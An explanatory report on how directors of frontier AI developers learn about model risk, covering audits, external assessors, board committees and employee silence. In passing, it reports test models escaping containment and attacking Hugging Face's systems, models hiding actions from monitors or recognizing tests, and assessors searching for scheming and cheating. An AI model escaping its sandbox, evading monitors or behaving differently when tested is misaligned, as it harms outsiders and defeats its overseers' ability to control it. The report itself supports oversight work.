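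The results also concern losses to the banks themselves. A bank's risk officer can learn from decades of data on unpaid loans, and the bank's shareholders lose money when the officer is wrong. A frontier developer has no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and most of the harm from one would fall on outsiders. The studies support giving a developer's risk officer high standing and a direct line to directors, which is easy to do, but they cannot show how much this would reduce the danger.

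### Internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should have internal auditors, as listed companies and banks already do. The auditors write their own reports, which executives are not supposed to be able to edit, and send them directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Gomez and colleagues explain that the head of internal audit proposes what to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the plan.

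Internal auditors mostly check the company's procedures. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for dangerous abilities before its own staff can use it. The auditors could compare the test dates with the dates when staff gained access, and report to the board that staff had twice gained access before the tests. They could do this without deciding whether either model was dangerous. A director who read only the test results, which were reassuring in both cases, would not learn that the company had broken its own rule.

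Schuett expects three benefits. Auditors could find safety practices that don't work, they could give directors a more accurate picture of the current level of risk, and employees with concerns could bring them to the auditors. He also concedes some limits:

- Audits add friction. Researchers must stop to answer questions and produce records, and a company racing its rivals will resent the delay.
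- Senior managers can capture the auditors. Executives who influence the auditors' budget or careers don't need to edit a report, because the auditors may avoid awkward subjects in the first place.
- Audits depend on able people. An auditor who doesn't understand how a safety test works may confirm that it took place without noticing that it was worthless.

The need for able auditors is probably the hardest of these to meet. A board can protect the auditors' budget and insist on the right to appoint and dismiss their head. But few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and the developers compete to hire those who understand the models. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an in-house head of audit bring in outside specialists. That helps with expertise, but it also increases the number of people who could leak technical secrets.

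Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases. Findings about a particular model go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its safeguards and the developer soon replaces it. Findings about who can approve a release, or how staff report an emergency, stay accurate for longer and take less technical skill to produce, so a new audit team might sensibly start with them. But a company with sound approval procedures can still approve a dangerous model if the danger is too new for anyone to have thought of testing for it.

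The evidence that internal audit works is modest. Schuett mentions a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, although perceived risk could have fallen more than actual risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud detection, areas where auditors know what to look for.

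### External assessors at Anthropic

An external assessor writes its own report, but the developer decides what the assessor sees and can usually remove confidential details before publication. Anthropic has let outsiders review the risk reports it writes about its own models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

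METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Directors who read the same report could have reached the right conclusion without knowing how weak the report's evidence was.

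The public version of the August 2026 report left out a doubt that appeared in the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly credited AI with a large speed-up in its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

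METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It criticizes the report for understating how much the models accelerated R&D. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as an estimate, but it obscured how close the estimated acceleration was to a factor of two and how uncertain the company was. If a board paper used the same wording, directors would be more confident in the estimate than the people who measured the acceleration.

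METR published that review on November 5, sixteen weeks after the mid-July date. The same day, it published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR did not request access to the unreleased models, so it relied partly on Anthropic's measurements. An error in those measurements could mislead both METR and Anthropic's executives.

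METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on important points. Directors can see company secrets, so they don't have to rely on that judgment, but they will see the full version only if someone gives it to them or they know to ask for it.

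Anthropic has given up some of its control over METR's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

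### External assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
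- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them, and help to fix problems.

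The METR and Transluce projects are especially relevant to a board because they check how well OpenAI's tests work. If an outsider finds failures that the company's monitors missed, directors learn how far to trust the other safety reports they receive.

The access is narrower than Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and considers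 their projects valuable, but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

Because of these limits, an assessor with good access to one training run may discover a serious fault in it and learn nothing about a different model that OpenAI's staff already use. Assessors might also miss internal messages showing that engineers were worried about something outside the agreed scope. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict access, since messages contain private and commercially valuable information, but by doing so it largely decides where outsiders look.

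### Which assessors report to directors

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The committee could therefore learn about a problem in an unreleased model that the public report leaves out.

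Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee if raising them with OpenAI's executives proves insufficient. It has accepted no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so directors can see where the assessment was incomplete. The work was due to begin in early December 2026, so the committee will not receive the findings until at least January.

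The other assessors' reports are for different readers. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research will publish two reports, which both directors and the public can read. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

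Anthropic presents METR's access mainly as a way of being accountable to the public. The company does not appear to have said publicly whether METR also briefs its directors or sends them unredacted reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, can request an external review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust had not done so and recommends that it request one next time. Both companies have signed the White House accord, under which external auditors are to report to a board committee, so Anthropic may yet have to set up a way for them to do so.

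### Confidential staff reports

An employee who reports directly to the board bypasses the chain of managers. Nobody should be able to edit the original report, but directors may read only a summary by the people who investigated it, who may work for the executives whose decisions the employee questioned. Boards can reduce that problem by asking for the original text with identifying details removed.

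California's SB 53 requires large developers to share certain staff reports with directors every quarter. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. Auditors who answer to the board would have less reason than a manager to suppress a complaint, and could check the company's records before passing it on.

Staff can also talk to external assessors, and Von Arx told NPR that such conversations help assessors find what they are missing. But if an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That removes much of the confidentiality for an employee worried about a manager's decision. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

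Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the public from rumors, since one engineer's impression may be wrong. It also gives OpenAI some control over which claims appear, although Apollo may say when OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Confidential reports depend on someone recognizing a danger and being willing to risk reporting it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR, and the firings may have made others less willing to report dangers. A board that receives no reports therefore cannot tell whether employees are satisfied, afraid or unaware that the reporting channel exists. It could ask how many employees know about the channel and how many used it last year.

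### How the companies score

Experts supported outside scrutiny before developers offered much of it. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 51 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society gave their opinions on 50 proposed safety practices, and 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. The survey measured what experts thought developers should do, so it is not evidence of how well such audits work.

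In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published more detailed scores for five companies. The table shows the scores, out of 100, most relevant to what directors hear.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System for reporting risk to senior management and the board | 50 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
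| Executive risk officer with sufficient resources | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Central risk function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal audit involved in AI governance | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of external auditors | 75 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

OpenAI had the best score for reporting risk but scored zero on having a risk officer, a central risk function and internal audit. By these ratings, it had a system for sending information upward but few people inside the company whose job was to check that information independently. The reporting score covers reporting to senior management and the board together, so a company could score fairly well even if most of its reports went no further than the chief executive.

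These scores are more than a year old and predate both METR's closer access at Anthropic and OpenAI's embedded assessors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including some on risk governance. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so a good rating does not show that directors receive the promised reports.

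The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) has newer but less specific grades. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Each grade combines four indicators rather than rating board reporting alone, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI does not mean that its directors are better informed.

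## Board safety committees and what they can stop

Information about a dangerous model helps only if somebody with authority acts on it. A group of directors may have any of four powers over a model:

- The right to be told means that management must send them certain information, such as test results, without waiting for a request.
- The right to ask lets them demand documents, question staff or commission a review.
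- The right to advise lets them recommend a delay, which management can refuse.
- Stop power is the formal authority to delay or halt the model's training, use or release.

In principle, any board can stop a release by overruling or dismissing the chief executive. But a release normally goes ahead unless someone brings the decision to the directors, so whether they can stop it in practice depends largely on whether the company's own rules require management to ask them first.

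### Committees, ethics boards and staff safety groups

Companies give similar names to bodies with very different powers. A board safety committee consists of directors, so the board can authorize it to make binding decisions. An AI ethics board usually consists of outside experts who advise the company but have no vote. A management safety group consists of employees, who know the models best but answer to the chief executive they may need to contradict.

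A company can ignore or abolish a body that only advises. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and shut it down a week later, after protests over two of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for policing technology for three years. In June 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, which had no way to block the plan. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

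An ethics board can have more power if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, and set up a separate trust and company to run the board. But Meta funds the trust and appoints its trustees, and the board rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is a management group that recommends whether to proceed with a model and on what conditions. Its members can examine a model long before any director hears of it, but executives make the final decision.

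### OpenAI's committee and the 2025 memorandum

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at first included the people it was meant to oversee and could only make recommendations to the board. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, Bajwa and Sriram reported for Reuters. The chief scientist and the head of security were also members. That September, Altman left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The other members at that point were directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

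In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object, relying on promises that OpenAI made in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit and not to the company whose models it reviews.
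- It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees. The chair also receives the information that those directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety.

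The nonprofit can also request access to the company's staff and research. If the two disagree about how much access is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. An executive therefore cannot properly argue to them that a delay would cost investors too much.

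On paper, the committee has all four powers. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. But OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties to the agreement and can end it whenever both agree.

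It is less clear whether the committee can stop anything before release. The memorandum mentions halting releases, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to a chronology by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Staff therefore decided at least twice whether to stop, and neither decision involved a release.

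The committee's approval right might cover such tests, since the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. A power to halt training would matter more as developers use unreleased models for more of their own work.

### Who decides first at OpenAI

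At OpenAI, executives make the first decision on dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, reviews reports on a model, including one on how well its safeguards work, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board committee oversees the decision. Within management, Altman or his designee makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

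This order lets engineers and executives settle most technical questions quickly, and four part-time directors could not run every safety review themselves. But the committee may then have to reverse a decision the chief executive has already made. Directors may be more reluctant to do that than to reject a proposal still under discussion, particularly after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and saw him return within days.

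The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that the framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework. An employee who read the April 2025 version would learn that leadership makes decisions and the committee oversees them, but not that the committee can stop a deployment.

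In May 2026, OpenAI adopted a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older framework, partly because it applies mainly to models used outside the company, while the older one also covers models that only staff use. The penalties under SB 53 apply to the newer framework, so promises that appear only in the older one are easier to abandon.

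Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman suggests that the committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had not resisted.

Kolter's account is better evidence than a charter because it describes what happened and he gave it under oath. It also suggests that the committee usually hears about a model early enough to ask questions. But Kolter chairs the committee he was describing, and the public does not know which models were delayed, for how long or why. A company that readily accepts a short delay might still fight an order to abandon its most valuable product. The committee's questions may have had more effect than its formal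 requests, perhaps because executives knew it could refuse to approve a release.

### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the trust to make directors accountable for how they balance profit against the public interest, something the law alone does not do. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, but the trust can still appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them choose the other three.

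A vacancy can leave the trust's appointees without a majority of the votes, even if the trust is entitled to fill a majority of the seats. In early October 2026, a vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, as loops explains. If the trust's three appointees had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, he could have decided the matter.

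The trust may also be able to intervene directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can block major decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, says that trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. Neither description makes clear whether the trust could block a model's release.

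Kahn lists four trustees as of October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. A fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. If trustees can expect to join management, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's decisions. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

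Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article about the prospectus, names its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan has useful experience because his company, Novartis, must show regulators that its drugs are safe before selling them, but running Novartis is a full-time job. Because Anthropic is a controlled company, Daniela Amodei can sit on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq would normally reserve for independent directors.

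### What Anthropic's directors are asked about releases

Executives decide whether Anthropic goes ahead with a model, and in most cases they tell the directors afterwards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets out the procedure. Staff write a risk report every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the report is adequate and about any resulting plans for development or release. They promptly send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the trust.

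Directors therefore get a good view of the reasoning, including staff objections that a summary might leave out. But Anthropic does not produce a new risk report for every model, so it can release a model between reports. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it regularly briefs the trust on risks, but neither step requires the directors' consent.

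The policy requires the board and the trust to approve a risk report only when a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed. Otherwise, the two executives can approve it alone. In a marginal risk analysis, the company argues that its own model adds little to a danger that already exists. Anthropic's executives might use one if they thought AI companies together were creating a high level of risk, but wanted to release a model anyway because rivals already offered something just as dangerous. Any developer in a race can make that argument, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

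This exception could be important, but executives have a lot of influence over when it applies. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and is one of the two people who would otherwise approve the report. If the officer decides that the argument about rivals played only a minor role, the directors learn of the decision afterwards in the usual way. They could then object that their approval was necessary, if the report describes the reasoning honestly.

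In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). Reviewers receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, so the directors may act before they read the reviewers' criticism. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may later require this.

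Anthropic's board still has general authority, and a majority of directors could order the chief executive to hold back a model. But they would have to raise the question themselves, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not appear to contain any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such releases. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has a contractual right of approval. It has more influence over a particular model than Anthropic's trust does, though the trust has more influence over the directors.

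### Committees at larger technology companies

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft sell many products besides AI models, and their boards have tended to divide risks by subject. The table compares board committees that have handled technology risks with other bodies that consider AI or online content.

| Company | Board committee | What the committee oversees | Other body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Risk and compliance committee, which Alphabet agreed to create in a 2025 settlement with shareholders | Compliance with laws and regulations | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to proceed with a model |
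| Meta | Privacy committee, which US regulators required in 2019 | Protection of users' data | The Oversight Board rules on posts |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible AI, along with climate, privacy and human rights | The Aether Committee advises executives on AI |

None of these committees has a job equivalent to deciding whether a model is safe to release. Microsoft's committee comes closest in subject, but it also covers climate change and human rights, which limits the time it has to study a model.

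Meta's privacy committee is nevertheless a useful precedent. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the company, then called Facebook, to create it after finding that it had misled users about their data. The committee's members must be independent, and only a supermajority shareholder vote can remove them. They approve the appointment of the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and an outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. A regulator could demand the same protections for an AI safety committee. The White House accord also calls for a committee of independent directors, but it does not say how hard it should be to remove them.

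### What BP's safety committee saw

A board committee devoted to safety can still fail to prevent a disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and found serious weaknesses in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. On the panel's advice, BP's board appointed an independent expert to report to it on the refineries' progress. The board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, made up of directors from outside management, also followed this work.

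On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Hours before the explosion, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings were abnormal, but the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to praise its seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

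BP's board had a dedicated committee and an outside expert who did not report through the chief executive, both of which reformers recommend for AI companies. But the expert's job was to examine refineries, so the directors could have read every report carefully and still learned little about how BP drilled wells. Injury rates were no substitute, because a crew that rarely slips or falls can still misread a pressure test.

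The committee also could not have corrected the test itself, because it monitored how executives managed safety rather than approving each step on a rig, and the crew had only hours to get the decision right. The directors' best opportunity came years earlier, when they could have asked which other parts of BP had the weaknesses found at Texas City.

A frontier developer could make the same mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, a committee might concentrate on whether models can escape from tests while a different danger develops in how staff use models for research. The BP disaster suggests that a committee should choose some of what it examines without waiting for an accident. It does not prove that such committees are useless, because it is a single case and any accidents that BP's committee helped to prevent would have gone unnoticed.

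### Learning of a release the day before

Suppose a committee can halt any release but hears about a new model only the day before launch. It has no time to order a new test or talk to the engineers who had doubts. A delay is also more expensive by then, because customers expect the model and the sales team has made promises.

A simple calculation shows how the added cost can change a careful director's decision. Let *p* be the chance that a delay would prevent a disaster, *H* the harm from that disaster and *C* the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words if:

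*p* > *C* / *H*

If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay planned a month ahead, a director should favor waiting when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a last-day delay is ten times as bad as a planned one, that threshold rises to 1 in 100. A director who estimates the chance at 1 in 200 would therefore hold the model back if the decision came a month ahead but release it if the decision came on the last day, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

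For the worst disasters, the harm *H* may be so large that the added cost hardly matters. The director's larger problem is then to estimate the probability *p* in one evening, using only evidence that management selected.

Late notice does less damage when the company needs the committee's approval to release a model, because the release waits until the directors are satisfied and executives who notify them late delay their own release. If the committee has only a right to halt, the model goes out unless the directors act, so management gains by telling them late. Kolter's account of releases held up by requests for data fits an approval requirement. A committee that has once refused to rush its review will probably get the papers earlier next time.

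A safety committee's right to approve model releases can become a formality. If the committee approves ten models in a row on a day's notice, executives will plan on the same notice for the eleventh. The right also applies only to releases, so the committee can't use it to stop staff from using a model inside the company for months beforehand.

### Should the same people sit on both boards?

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. For most of the year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only exception. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026, is the second director who doesn't sit on both boards.

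There is a reasonable case for having some directors sit on both boards. Shared directors hear about new models, budgets and launch plans directly, without depending on the company to inform the nonprofit, and can raise a safety concern before the company has spent a year building the product. Two entirely separate boards might obstruct each other, or leave the nonprofit's directors with authority over a business they barely understand.

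The case against having the same directors on both boards is that people who have approved a product's budget and sales targets are poorly placed to judge whether to stop it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain adds that two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Those companies might suffer if OpenAI withheld a model they wanted. OpenAI must train directors on both boards annually in their duties to the mission, but its own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

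Kolter's role as an observer weakens the argument for overlap, because an observer hears what the company's directors hear without voting on its business plans. Christiano is also a nonvoting observer, and the rest of the safety committee could stay informed in the same way. Some overlap among the nonprofit's other directors would do less harm, because they would not be reviewing the safety of products they had helped to approve. But if most of the committee's members sit on both boards, they could still outvote an independent chair.

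### Can outsiders judge a model?

Some critics doubt that part-time directors can soundly judge a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. A test may fail to reveal what a model can do, or a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. Directors without technical training could approve a dangerous model because the charts look reassuring, or hold back a safe one because a single example frightened them. These critics think the staff who work with the model every day should make the decision.

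Those staff have an incentive to be optimistic, since their careers and often their wealth depend on the company's success. Many important questions also require little specialist knowledge. A director can ask who disagreed with the recommendation, which tests the team skipped for lack of time, and what result would have led it to postpone the launch. When a question does require expertise, outsiders can have it. METR's staff found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports, and Kolter is a machine learning researcher.

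The two companies' overseers differ a lot in expertise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may be adequate for choosing directors, where judgment of character matters more than knowledge of models. Limited safety expertise would be a greater weakness if the trustees had to decide within days whether an argument about marginal risk was sound.

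Even an expert director needs time and staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Without such staff, the committee would have to rely mainly on the company's employees to explain the company's tests. OpenAI could fix this cheaply, and the company must supply the nonprofit with reasonable resources at no charge. A few researchers who worked only for the committee could rerun an important test, or tell the directors if there had not been enough time to check it.

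## Why candid discussion of risk fails at the top

A committee with the power to stop a release won't use it if nobody tells the directors what is wrong. Often somebody in the company knows, and no rule prevents that person from speaking. People stay quiet for reasons ranging from embarrassment to fear of a lawsuit, and a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

### Softening bad news

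People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they did not cause it and have nothing to lose. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in a 1970 experiment. Some participants heard that another participant, Glen, should call home about good news, and others heard that he should call about bad news. Those who heard the news was good were more willing to tell Glen what to expect. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

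The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* says the experiment on people's reluctance to deliver bad news was designed to exclude other explanations. The participants had no history with Glen, the intended recipient, and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for telling him. An engineer who reports a failed safety test to an executive may risk a bonus, a promotion and a working relationship, so the reluctance is probably stronger inside a company.

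Putting bad news in writing may not make people much more willing to share it. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news to give face to face, by text message or by email. They were most reluctant when the news was bad, whichever channel the other person had used to contact them. The results were more consistent with a private fear of upsetting the recipient than with a wish to look good, the explanation earlier work had emphasized. If a company replaces conversations with an online form, employees may therefore still hesitate to report bad news.

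People may also be more reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment in which researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than bad, but only when the message was important. Returning a stranger's postcard is very different from reporting to a board, but if the pattern holds inside companies, directors will hear about small problems more reliably than large ones.

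People in a company rarely need to lie to soften a warning. For example, a tester might report that a model hid its actions from a monitor in 3 of 40 runs. The research director summarizes this as "occasional gaps in monitoring", and the board paper then lists monitoring as "on track, with minor issues". Each writer could defend their wording as a sensible simplification, but the directors never learn that the model hid its actions.

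The 1970 experiment also suggests a simple remedy. Vaswani (2014), in *Behaviour Change*, recounts that all but one of the participants gave Glen the message once he asked about it. Directors could likewise ask the people who ran the tests for their most worrying result, rather than wait for them to volunteer it. This takes researchers' time, and a chief executive may resent directors who bypass the usual reporting chain. It also works less well if researchers could lose their jobs for answering honestly, a danger the participants did not face.

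### How silence becomes normal

Employees learn from one another whether it is safe to speak. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about problems, and that this silence becomes collective. They attribute it mainly to top managers, who fear criticism and often believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. People also tend to consider criticism from subordinates less accurate than criticism from superiors.

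Managers who think this way ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees then talk to each other about what they have seen. If someone misses a promotion soon after objecting to a plan, colleagues may conclude that the objection was the reason, even if it wasn't. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* predicts that the problem will be worse in companies with many layers of management and in those whose top team has long been together. Anthropic's seven co-founders are still together and hold half the votes, so the second condition deserves attention there, though long acquaintance can also make people more willing to disagree.

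There is reasonably good evidence that employees often stay silent, although the samples are small or dated. In a survey of 845 line managers cited by Morrison and Milliken, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in 2003, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. Neither figure measures how often the withheld concerns were correct or serious.

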